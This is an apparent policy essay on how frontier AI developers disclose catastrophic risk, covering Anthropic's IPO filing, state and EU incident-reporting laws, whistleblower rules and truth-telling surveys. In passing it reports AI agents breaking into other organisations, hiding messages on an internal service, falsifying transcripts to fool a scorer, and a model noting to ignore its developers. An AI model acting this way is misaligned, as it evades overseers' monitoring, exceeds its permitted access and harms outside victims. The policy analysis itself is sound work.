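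It is hard to say how long Anthropic knew before the public did. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the second amendment, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If Anthropic changed its mind only in early November, it knew just days before the public. The content of the news was more surprising than its timing. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outside researchers, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

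Fear of lawsuits may have prompted the disclosure, but METR's study, published on 5 November between the two amendments, is another likely cause. Anthropic would have looked evasive if it had kept telling investors less than METR was telling everyone. The SEC could also have asked for changes. Rijo thinks the first amendment updated the accounts rather than responding to SEC staff, but outsiders could not check this in November because the SEC usually waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its correspondence.

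Anthropic published the decision without most of the evidence for it. According to Zinner, the amendment does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from the published study. An investor would have to learn what a forecast was before suing the company for misrepresenting it.

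The amendment also did not commit Anthropic to slowing down. The company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy describes plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

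### Unusually stark or unusually mild

Journalists mostly found the risk factors alarming. Nolan called them "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company trying to go public, and the Hindustan Times reacted similarly in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, was less impressed by the length of the list, since companies going public commonly publish long ones.

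Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot", along with its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The main sentence on existential risk supports his reading. It refers to "advanced AI systems" in general, without specifying who would misuse them or give them too much autonomy, so a reader could forget that Anthropic is building such systems and deciding how much autonomy they get.

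A paragraph about the end of humanity is extraordinary compared with SpaceX's prospectus, but rather tame compared with what Anthropic's own people had been saying since September. The second comparison, Mowshowitz's, is better for estimating the risk, because careful outsiders already knew what those people had said. The prospectus's milder language still should not reassure outsiders much, since lawyers had an obvious reason to tone it down.

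Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a bet on AI that improves AI, with Anthropic claiming it will lose to its rivals if the bet fails. On that reading, the acceleration that worries safety researchers is also a reason to buy the shares. Investors showed little sign of alarm at the November amendments. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reports that, according to people familiar with the sale, investors had already placed enough orders to cover it in that price range.

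### Executives' numbers

Anthropic apparently put no probability of catastrophe in the prospectus, since none of the detailed accounts of it mentions one and journalists would be unlikely to leave one out. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei did give one in public, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", at an Axios event in September 2025. He meant outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse. Nolan gives his estimate as 10% to 25%, but describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a much narrower event.

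These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's formal documents. Amodei's 25% covers AI from every company and has no time limit, Hubinger's figure is for extinction within a decade, and the "very low" risk in Anthropic's system cards covers only current models. All three could be true. A regulator charging a fee based on risk would need the probability that one company's models cause a catastrophe in a given period, and none of these statements provides it.

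Amodei has also been more specific about timing than his company was in the prospectus. According to KSAT, he warned in September that a swarm of agents directed by an AI might be able to seize the whole internet in as little as six months to a year. In the prospectus, the company warned investors that autonomous systems could cause harm at scale without human intervention, but it gave no date, so unlike Amodei's prediction, the warning could never be proved false.

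### Why lawyers prefer lists to estimates

Investors expect dozens of warnings in a prospectus, so adding another does a company little harm, while omitting one can expose it to liability if the event occurs and the share price falls. A numerical estimate is riskier than a warning. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a document is not false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis. If Anthropic had put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, lawyers for disappointed shareholders could have searched its files for employees who believed it was 20% and asked why the prospectus didn't mention them.

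Liability therefore pushes companies towards warnings they would give in any case. By Bayes' rule, a general warning of catastrophe should barely change a reader's estimate if Anthropic would have printed it whether its private tests were frightening or reassuring. A revision is more informative, because someone had to decide that the old text was no longer adequate. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic was close to its threshold. If the company would add the "imminently" warning 60% of the time when it was close and 5% of the time when it was not, adding it should raise her estimate to 75%. These percentages are invented, but they show why 15 days of amendments could be more informative than 93 pages of risk factors.

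Materiality is a further problem because it depends on what matters to investors, who cannot lose more than their shares are worth. At the top of the price range, Anthropic would be worth about $1 trillion. If its models had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected cost to the public would be $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders would be at most $1 billion, or about eight cents on a $78 share. A sensible investor could ignore a danger that a government could not, since the price range alone was $8 wide.

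By contrast, Amodei's 25% could take nearly $20 off the value of the same share, but an investor might still ignore it. If AI destroyed civilisation, shares in every other company would be worthless too, so the danger gives no reason to buy those instead. Investors would also be unable to sue Anthropic. The threat of a lawsuit is most useful for events that investors would survive and that would lower the share price, such as a theft of weights or an attack by a company's agents on a customer. A regulator would also like to hear about such near-misses early, but the law on selling shares does not require a company to report each one as it happens.

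Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would handle extinction as a risk factor. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June but had not set a date for a sale. No public version seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide how to describe the attack on Hugging Face and the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Even investors who cared nothing about the model's dishonesty would want to know about the cancelled launch, because OpenAI lost a product.

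## What disclosure laws compel and what they miss

Securities law protects people who might lose money on Anthropic's shares. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws to protect the wider public by making frontier developers publish safety plans and report certain incidents. None of these laws requires a developer to say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and most of the incidents of 2026 probably fall outside the state laws' reporting requirements.

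### Who must report, and to whom

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers anyone who uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, but most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

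A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

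New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies most of California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. That period can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

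The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
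| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
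| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. When Anthropic published its prospectus, its revenue was running at about $70 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of that annual revenue would be about $2 billion. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company might fear the bad publicity of a lawsuit from the attorney general more than the fine.

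### Most near-misses do not count as incidents

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- harm results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

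These laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a thief copied all the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic would apparently have no duty to report it under the first item until somebody was hurt, though a regulator would want to know well before then.

Only the fourth item clearly covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, and it requires the model to have deceived the developer. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal and the Claude models that breached four organisations attacked outsiders, and the model that applied for visas deceived the State Department. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Some agents arguably deceived OpenAI by falsifying parts of their transcripts to mislead the automated scorer, but they also discussed their plans openly in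 reasoning that OpenAI could have read. The clearest match among the 2026 cases may be the unreleased model that wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developers' messages, though OpenAI could argue that this was disobedience rather than deception.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route into other systems. If a state had counted the agents' behaviour in June as a critical incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI would have had to give only the date, the reason the event qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An official reading that statement might have been no more alarmed than OpenAI's on-call staff were.

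The state laws also do not require a developer to tell the victim. If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to inform California officials by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia, but those officials would have had no duty to pass the warning on.

Kolt and colleagues had proposed a wider duty in 2024, under which developers would report harms that did not materialise, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and cases in which the company's own safety procedures failed or were not followed. Under that proposal, OpenAI would have had to report the message board whether or not it counted as deception.

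### The five kinds of private information

| Private information | What the state laws require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities | A quarterly summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Any report triggered by first internal use |
| Internal test results | Published summaries when a model is released | Transcripts, and published results for models never released |
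| Near-misses | A report if a model deceives its developer and this shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Most cases that harmed nobody |
| Security posture | A description of how the company protects weights | Results of attempted break-ins, and thefts that injure nobody |
| Safety culture | A description of internal governance; in Illinois, an auditor's view of internal controls | How often managers overrule staff who raise concerns |

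Of the things developers know, disclosure laws cover internal test results best, but developers only have to publish them once they make a model available to someone else. Anthropic would have had to publish a report on Mythos Preview when it gave the model to partners on 7 April, but not when its own staff began using it on 24 February. OpenAI does not have to publish one on GPT-6.1 Astra if it never releases the model.

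The laws cover internal deployment only in general terms. Anthropic's 24-hour review before it launched Mythos Preview internally could count as an assessment that belongs in a quarterly summary, but California doesn't specify how much detail that summary needs. California also lets the developer choose another "reasonable" schedule instead of reporting every three months, while in New York the new office has to agree to any such change. The European Code asks for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop and evaluate other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what a company should disclose about those uses.

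Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment with them. The table's last two rows fit that finding, because a company can describe its governance at length without disclosing whether anyone inside it can stop a test.

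Employees' probability estimates do not appear in the table because no state requires developers to disclose them. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The safest course under this rule is to give no estimate, although proving that an executive broke it by giving a false one would require showing what she really believed.

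### Protection for employees

California and Illinois partly make up for these omissions by protecting whistleblowers. In California, a company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Contracts may not prevent such reports either. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

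A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. That probably includes OpenAI's incident responders, but not an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations of SB 53. But whistleblowing cases in AI often involve dangerous conduct that is legal, which was the complaint in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

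Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI shows where SB 53's protection might stop. If he had been a covered employee, the law might have protected his security memo to board members, but it would not have protected the document he shared with outside researchers. The law's list of permitted recipients does not include outside researchers or journalists.

California's rule on proof may matter more than its list of who can receive protected reports. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI and the three employees who say it dismissed them for speaking about safety disagree about whether it would have dismissed them anyway.

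### The federal position

When CNA reviewed the subject on 16 September 2026, no US federal law required developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Older rules cover some consequences of that behaviour. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about its safeguards. But if a developer finds alarming behaviour in its own tests, and no one is harmed and no data leaks, it may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone.

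Members of Congress have proposed to change this. One bill would make companies report model behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. This requirement would cover more than the states' definition, because a model can evade oversight without deceiving anyone. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation. Aydogan reports that the force's statement to Axios included no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that stayed silent would risk angering the administration, which may deter firms that want government contracts and export licences. But the administration could stop caring about the obligation at any time.

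A federal rule could also replace some of the state duties. The three states let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of their own if officials have designated the federal one as at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits. An announcement without deadlines or penalties is unlikely to qualify.

### What the public can see so far

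Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these laws work. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. If OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to California, the public would know only if OpenAI or an official chose to announce it. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first public summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

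California must anonymise and aggregate the information in its summary. Because there are only a handful of large developers, a reader might still guess which company had which incident, so officials may have to remove much of the detail. An insurer would then learn roughly how many incidents the industry had reported, but could not use that number to price one company's coverage.

### The reward for not looking

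A duty to report what a company knows can discourage it from finding out. The economist Steven Shavell modelled this incentive in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), where a seller can pay to learn the quality of its goods before selling them. If disclosure is voluntary, the seller announces good news and withholds bad news. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller found a fault or never checked, so checking tends to be profitable. If the seller must disclose whatever it finds, losses from bad news offset gains from good news on average, so checking is profitable only if the seller can use the information in some other way.

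Shavell thought this usually favoured making sellers disclose, because they would otherwise spend too much on checks that only got them a better price. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because most of the benefit of a developer reading its old logs may go to people who never bought anything from it, such as the next organisation its agents would have attacked, and those people are worse off if it reads fewer logs.

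Suppose a company could search its old transcripts for serious incidents at a cost of $1 million. It has a 30% chance of finding one, and fixing the cause early would save it $10 million. The search would save $3 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the company runs it. But if the company must report anything it finds, and a report would cost it $20 million in lost sales and delayed launches, the expected cost of reporting is $6 million. The search would then lose $4 million on average, so the company doesn't run it. Raising the fine for hiding known incidents wouldn't change that decision, because the company doesn't know of any.

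The wording of the state laws allows developers to disclose less by investigating less. California's reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, and developers must summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to summarise. Its framework must cover how it assesses internal use, which prevents it from doing nothing, but the developer writes the framework itself. New York and Illinois narrow the gap by starting the deadline when a developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but it cannot form that belief from logs that no one has read.

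The events of 2026 do not show companies behaving this way, at least not openly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records and published embarrassing results. They had strong reasons to look once the public was paying attention, and the law gave them little reason to avoid it, since most of what they found was probably not reportable under SB 53. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's admission. That delay fits Shavell's reasoning slightly better, but Anthropic could also have been busy or not have thought to look.

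Failing to look is one of several ways a company can keep risk evidence from others. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, used the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to sort these practices into four types:

- influencing which research happens and how;
- controlling who sees the results;
- shaping whether people trust the evidence;
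- avoiding or limiting any recognition of the risk.

The state laws deal mainly with who sees research results and do much less about research that never happens. They also let the developer judge first whether an event shows a "materially increased" risk, so a reluctant company can easily avoid recognising one. Companies can fall short in these ways without acting in bad faith, as Anthropic's mistaken first answer to METR about its training suggests.

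### Requiring companies to look

Legislators can require the search as well as the report. Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experiments and risk assessments by outsiders among their seven policy options. In the invented example, a $1 million fine for skipping the search would be too small, since the search costs the company a net $4 million. The expected fine would have to exceed $4 million, and an inspector would have to notice that no search was done.

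Another proposal is to expand legal privileges, perhaps by keeping the results of a voluntary search out of later lawsuits. Companies would then be less afraid to search, but victims would find it harder to prove their cases. Lower penalties for companies that find and report their own incidents would also reduce that fear.

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory checking. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result. In the version of the bill published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company complied, where it deviated, and whether senior staff have the power to carry out its safety plans. The check on senior staff's power is the closest any of the three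 states comes to examining safety culture.

However, the audit measures a company mainly against its own framework. A developer could fail for breaking a promise to read every agent's log within a week, yet it would pass if it had promised only to "monitor as appropriate." The state receives the report with the company's redactions, so its officials may know less than the auditor they rely on. A company must keep redacted information for five years, but the three states do not require it to keep its agents' logs.

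A stronger law could require developers to keep those logs for a fixed period and search them within, say, 30 days. An auditor could test the search by planting ten fake break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the company finds. This test would have been useful for Anthropic's first review, which missed an actual break-in. Good capability tests would be harder to write into law because models outgrow them quickly. A regulator who could update the required tests every few months would do better than a legislature, and New York has given its new office the power to make rules.

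Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company over time. An embedded evaluator could see a warning while staff were still deciding how to respond, whereas a yearly auditor would almost certainly arrive too late. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator could have questioned the 27 June decision to let the test run continue. But no state requires companies to admit evaluators, and a company that does so voluntarily can generally limit what they see or ask them to leave. A law could fix both problems by giving evaluators a right of access and letting them take concerns straight to a regulator.

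### What disclosure costs

The three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify what they removed. Without such a rule, a company that discovered a better training method would have to reveal it to competitors. But the evidence most relevant to risk may also be the most commercially valuable, as it was when Anthropic redacted much of METR's study of the company's research. Illinois handles this sensibly by letting companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read sensitive files on site.

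Details of safeguards can also help attackers, but withholding them from outside testers can leave weaknesses unfound. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways to defeat the filters, including universal methods, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Officials who receive such information have to protect it, and an emergency management agency may have little practice guarding information that a foreign intelligence service wants. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs, followed by the technical competence to understand the reports.

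The effect of disclosure on rivals is less obvious. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) modelled two competitors who each trade safety against performance in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A competitor with capability x that devotes s to safety performs at x − s, and less safety means a higher chance of disaster. When both learn how capable the other is, each is tempted to reduce safety to get ahead if they are close. If they are far apart, both can be careful, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead has little to fear.

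Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), the slightest lead guaranteed victory, and publishing capabilities made a disaster more likely when rivalry was fierce enough. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when small leads are very decisive. When luck matters more, a company gains less by skimping on safety, and public knowledge makes the race safer.

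People therefore have more reason to worry about publishing capabilities if they expect the first company that automates AI research to pull permanently ahead than if they expect several companies to keep sharing the market. The companies already know a good deal about each other from released models, so the extra danger from a regulator's report is probably small, especially if it stays confidential. The model is also about sharing capabilities, whereas much of the private information in the 2026 cases was about failures. If OpenAI had told its competitors in June that agents were leaving each other messages on a package server, the competitors would have learned little about building a stronger model, but they could have checked their own servers.

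## Whether a truth-telling mechanism would add anything to compelled disclosure

A disclosure law can make a company hand over logs and test results, but not what its staff think they mean. Trout proposed to pay for that judgement. Under his scheme, anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover catastrophes too large for private insurers. Every year or so, officials would ask a panel of experts, including the developers, how likely particular disasters were within a given time, for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A government agency would separately estimate how much harm each disaster would do.

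The case for this survey depends on four premises:

- Government inspectors cannot close the information gap cheaply.
- Developers' estimates of the risk carry information that others lack.
- The Bayesian Truth Serum makes honest answers pay, even for a company that wants a low fee.
- An estimate conveys what a secret implies about the risk without exposing the secret.

Trout wrote in 2024, when there was little experience with outside inspection of frontier developers. Experience since then supports some of these premises better than others.

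### How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores an answer

One can pay a weather forecaster according to whether it rained. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which experts were honest about it. Drazen Prelec, who published the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004, avoided the problem by scoring people's answers against one another. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Every answer then gets an information score:

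information score = ln (actual share giving the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If 30% of respondents choose an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions is 20%, everyone who chose it scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41. If the two percentages were swapped, they would score about −0.41. A separate part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, so respondents have a reason to make them carefully.

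People can expect to score best by answering honestly because they tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose the question is whether the yearly chance of some disaster is above 2%. People who believe it is expect 40% of respondents to say yes, while people who believe it isn't expect only 10% to say yes. A believer therefore expects the geometric mean of the predictions to be about 17%, below the actual share of 40%, since most respondents will have predicted 10%. She expects to score 0.83 for saying yes and −0.24 for saying no. A doubter expects 0.04 for saying no and −0.14 for saying yes. Both do best by telling the truth, provided they expect most other people to do so too.

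Prelec's original result assumed a very large number of respondents who started from the same beliefs and differed only in what they had since observed. That assumption fits AI companies poorly, because some people joined them because they already feared the technology. The score also rewards surprisingly common answers whether or not they are right, so if everyone in the industry shares a mistake, they can all report it honestly without losing money.

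According to MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page, researchers have applied the method to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts. Trout says the available studies agree with the theory but it needs more tests. A chess player has little reason to lie about a position, whereas a developer could save a lot of money by lying about its models.

### What inspectors have managed to find

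The premise that inspection is too expensive looks weaker than it did in 2024. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, and METR found Anthropic's mistaken account of its own training by asking follow-up questions. Such costs are tiny next to a fee meant to cover a disaster costing billions of dollars. A survey also costs money, because its payments must outweigh the savings from lying.

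A lack of skilled people limits inspections more than a lack of money does. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. A questionnaire has the advantage that it could cover every developer in a fraction of that time.

But a yearly survey would also be slow to detect events that unfold within weeks or months. Anthropic took six weeks to go from first using Mythos Preview internally to announcing it, and OpenAI's agents went from their first message to an attack on another company in about two months. Inspectors based at the companies could have seen both as they happened. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why such delays matter when companies have agreed to slow down. If a company agrees to move at a fraction g of full speed but secretly races for a time L before being detected, it gains a lasting lead of L × (1 − g). If the agreed pace is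 half speed, six months of cheating would produce a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In the model, companies keep to the slower pace however long detection takes if racing is dangerous enough, and never do if the danger is low enough. The speed of detection matters between those extremes, and the paper suggests an embedded evaluator such as METR as one way to make detection faster.

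### What developers' estimates would have contained

Developers sometimes hold judgements that would improve an outsider's estimate. A well-designed survey might have revealed Anthropic's private doubt about whether AI had already doubled the pace of its research, or why its Responsible Scaling Officer was confident that Mythos Preview could not replace researchers.

A truth-telling mechanism would have brought out much less about the Hugging Face attack, because the people most likely to answer for OpenAI did not know about the message board. A survey also reveals nothing directly about records that no one has examined.

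Trout's partial answer to this is that larger payments would encourage respondents to gather more information. If that worked, it would help offset the incentive not to look that disclosure laws can create. But under the Bayesian Truth Serum, an employee who reads old transcripts for a month and finds an escape nobody else knows about will earn more only if her new answer turns out to be surprisingly common. She might do better by spending the month finding out what her colleagues think. A government that wants someone to read the logs can pay for that directly or require it.

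Once inspectors can examine the logs and the models, a survey can still add people's suggestions about where to look and their judgement of what the evidence means. Only the judgement needs a truth-telling mechanism, because inspectors can check the suggestions themselves. For example, if an engineer tells an inspector to check the package server, the inspector can check it.

### Making honesty pay for a company that wants a low fee

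Trout recognises that developers would want to understate the risk, and offers several remedies. One is to raise the payments for honest answers until they outweigh the savings from lying. Suppose 100 experts, including the developer, estimate the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, and the developer's fee is their average estimate multiplied by $100 billion. A developer that believes 4% but reports 1% lowers the average by 0.03 percentage points and its fee by $30 million. Officials would have to pay it over $30 million more for the honest answer than for the false one. With ten experts, the difference would have to exceed $300 million.

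Trout would also fill most of the panel with independent experts who have no stake in the fee. That makes lying less profitable for the developer, but it also means that the developer's knowledge has less effect on the fee. In the panel of 100, if the developer honestly answers 4% and everybody else says 1%, the fee rises by only $30 million, although the developer's information may justify raising it by $3 billion.

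Prelec and two colleagues later proposed solving this problem by choosing the answer that proves more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gives it. This could reveal what a small group knows, but the smaller the group, the more the result depends on small errors. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 employees, ten habitual pessimists and five people who know about a message board put the risk at 10%, so 1.5% of employees give that answer. If their colleagues predicted that 1% would give it, the fifteen each score 0.41, and the method picks their answer. If their colleagues predicted 2%, the fifteen each score −0.29, and the five who knew about the message board would have earned more by hiding what they knew.

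Under a third remedy, officials would ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The developer could no longer lower its fee by lying, but officials would also lose what it knows about its own models, which is most of its private information. Google, for example, could not have told the government about a message board inside OpenAI, though it could have reported a useful general lesson, such as that agents in hacking tests tend to escape.

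Companies would still have reasons to distort their answers about one another. Trout sees this as an advantage, because developers that agreed to keep everyone's fees low would each be tempted to break the agreement and raise their competitors' fees. But a company with that motive might exaggerate the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs that each have a private warning system and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share their evidence. If a lab shares evidence selectively to make a danger look worse, its rival stops trusting the evidence. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it independently. Even compelling warnings can fail to produce joint action, because each lab fears losing its place in the race. A government surveying competitors would have the same reason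 to doubt their answers, and could settle those doubts most easily by seeing the evidence.

Collusion is another weakness. Trout would fine it heavily, reward whistleblowers modestly, and bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and people in San Francisco who move between them can learn what the others think without a formal survey.

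The proposed fee has a separate problem that the Bayesian Truth Serum cannot fix. Trout recommends basing it on "effective compute", the amount of calculation used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the method. If the survey asked only about models of a given size, two developers training models of that size would pay the same fee, even if one guarded its model much more carefully. That is close to the crude pricing he criticises in nuclear power. For the fee to reward care, the survey would have to ask about each developer separately, and the independent majority could answer only if someone had shown them evidence about each company.

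### Conveying a risk without revealing the secret

Trout's argument about secrecy is more persuasive. A developer could report that a new training method had raised its estimate from 1% to 3% without describing the method. A single probability would give competitors far less to copy than the forecasts that Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

A trusted inspector can do much the same thing, as METR did at Anthropic. Officials can also ask the inspector why the number rose and which safeguard to repair, which they cannot learn from a probability alone. But an inspector who sees a secret could leak it. If a developer will not show some information to anyone, an estimate may be all officials can get.

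### When silence is bad news

Governments may need to compel less disclosure than it seems, because companies with good results have a reason to publish them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this argument in 1981. Suppose five companies have tested their models, and the results put their yearly chances of causing a disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Officials can verify any result they see, and they charge each silent company for the average risk of all the silent companies.

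If nobody publishes, everyone pays for a 3% risk, so the companies at 1% and 2% publish their results to pay less. The average among the silent companies rises to 4%, so the company at 3% publishes too. The average is then 4.5%, so the company at 4% publishes. Only the company at 5% stays silent, and officials can infer its result, so they learn every company's result without a survey or a legal duty to disclose.

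The argument depends on officials knowing that every company has results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, which could move the share price without changing what the company will earn. His explanation allows that the manager may have no information. Suppose each company in the example has only a 50% chance of having run the test, with the five results equally likely if it has, and officials cannot tell which companies have run it. Companies with results of 4% or 5% can then stay silent among the untested ones, whose average risk is 3%. The average risk across all silent companies is about 3.4%, so for a $100 billion disaster, a silent company at 5% would pay about $3.4 billion instead of $5 billion.

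Before July 2026, a developer that had reported no break-ins by its agents might have had none, might have concealed some, or might not have searched its records. Anthropic turned out not to have searched. If a law required companies to search and an auditor confirmed that they did, ignorance would no longer be an innocent explanation for a company's silence. Officials could then reasonably assume the worst about a company that refused to show what it found.

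Trade secrets also make silence harder to interpret. Dye treats information whose release could change a company's future earnings as a separate category, and says companies rarely disclose it for obvious reasons. Anthropic withheld evidence about what caused the acceleration seen with Mythos Preview, and that evidence was reassuring. An official who treated every redaction as bad news would have drawn the wrong conclusion, which a confidential inspection could have corrected.

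### How economists measure what the insured know

Economists have developed tests for whether customers know more about their own risk than an insurer does. Drivers who know they are dangerous should buy fuller cover, so among drivers who look identical to the insurer, those with fuller cover should have more accidents. *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori 1999) explains how Chiappori and Bernard Salanié looked for this pattern in France. They grouped drivers by observable characteristics, then checked whether the choice of cover and the occurrence of an accident were independent within each group. They used only inexperienced drivers because insurers set prices partly by driving record, and an economist who left out that record could mistake something the insurer knew for something only the driver knew.

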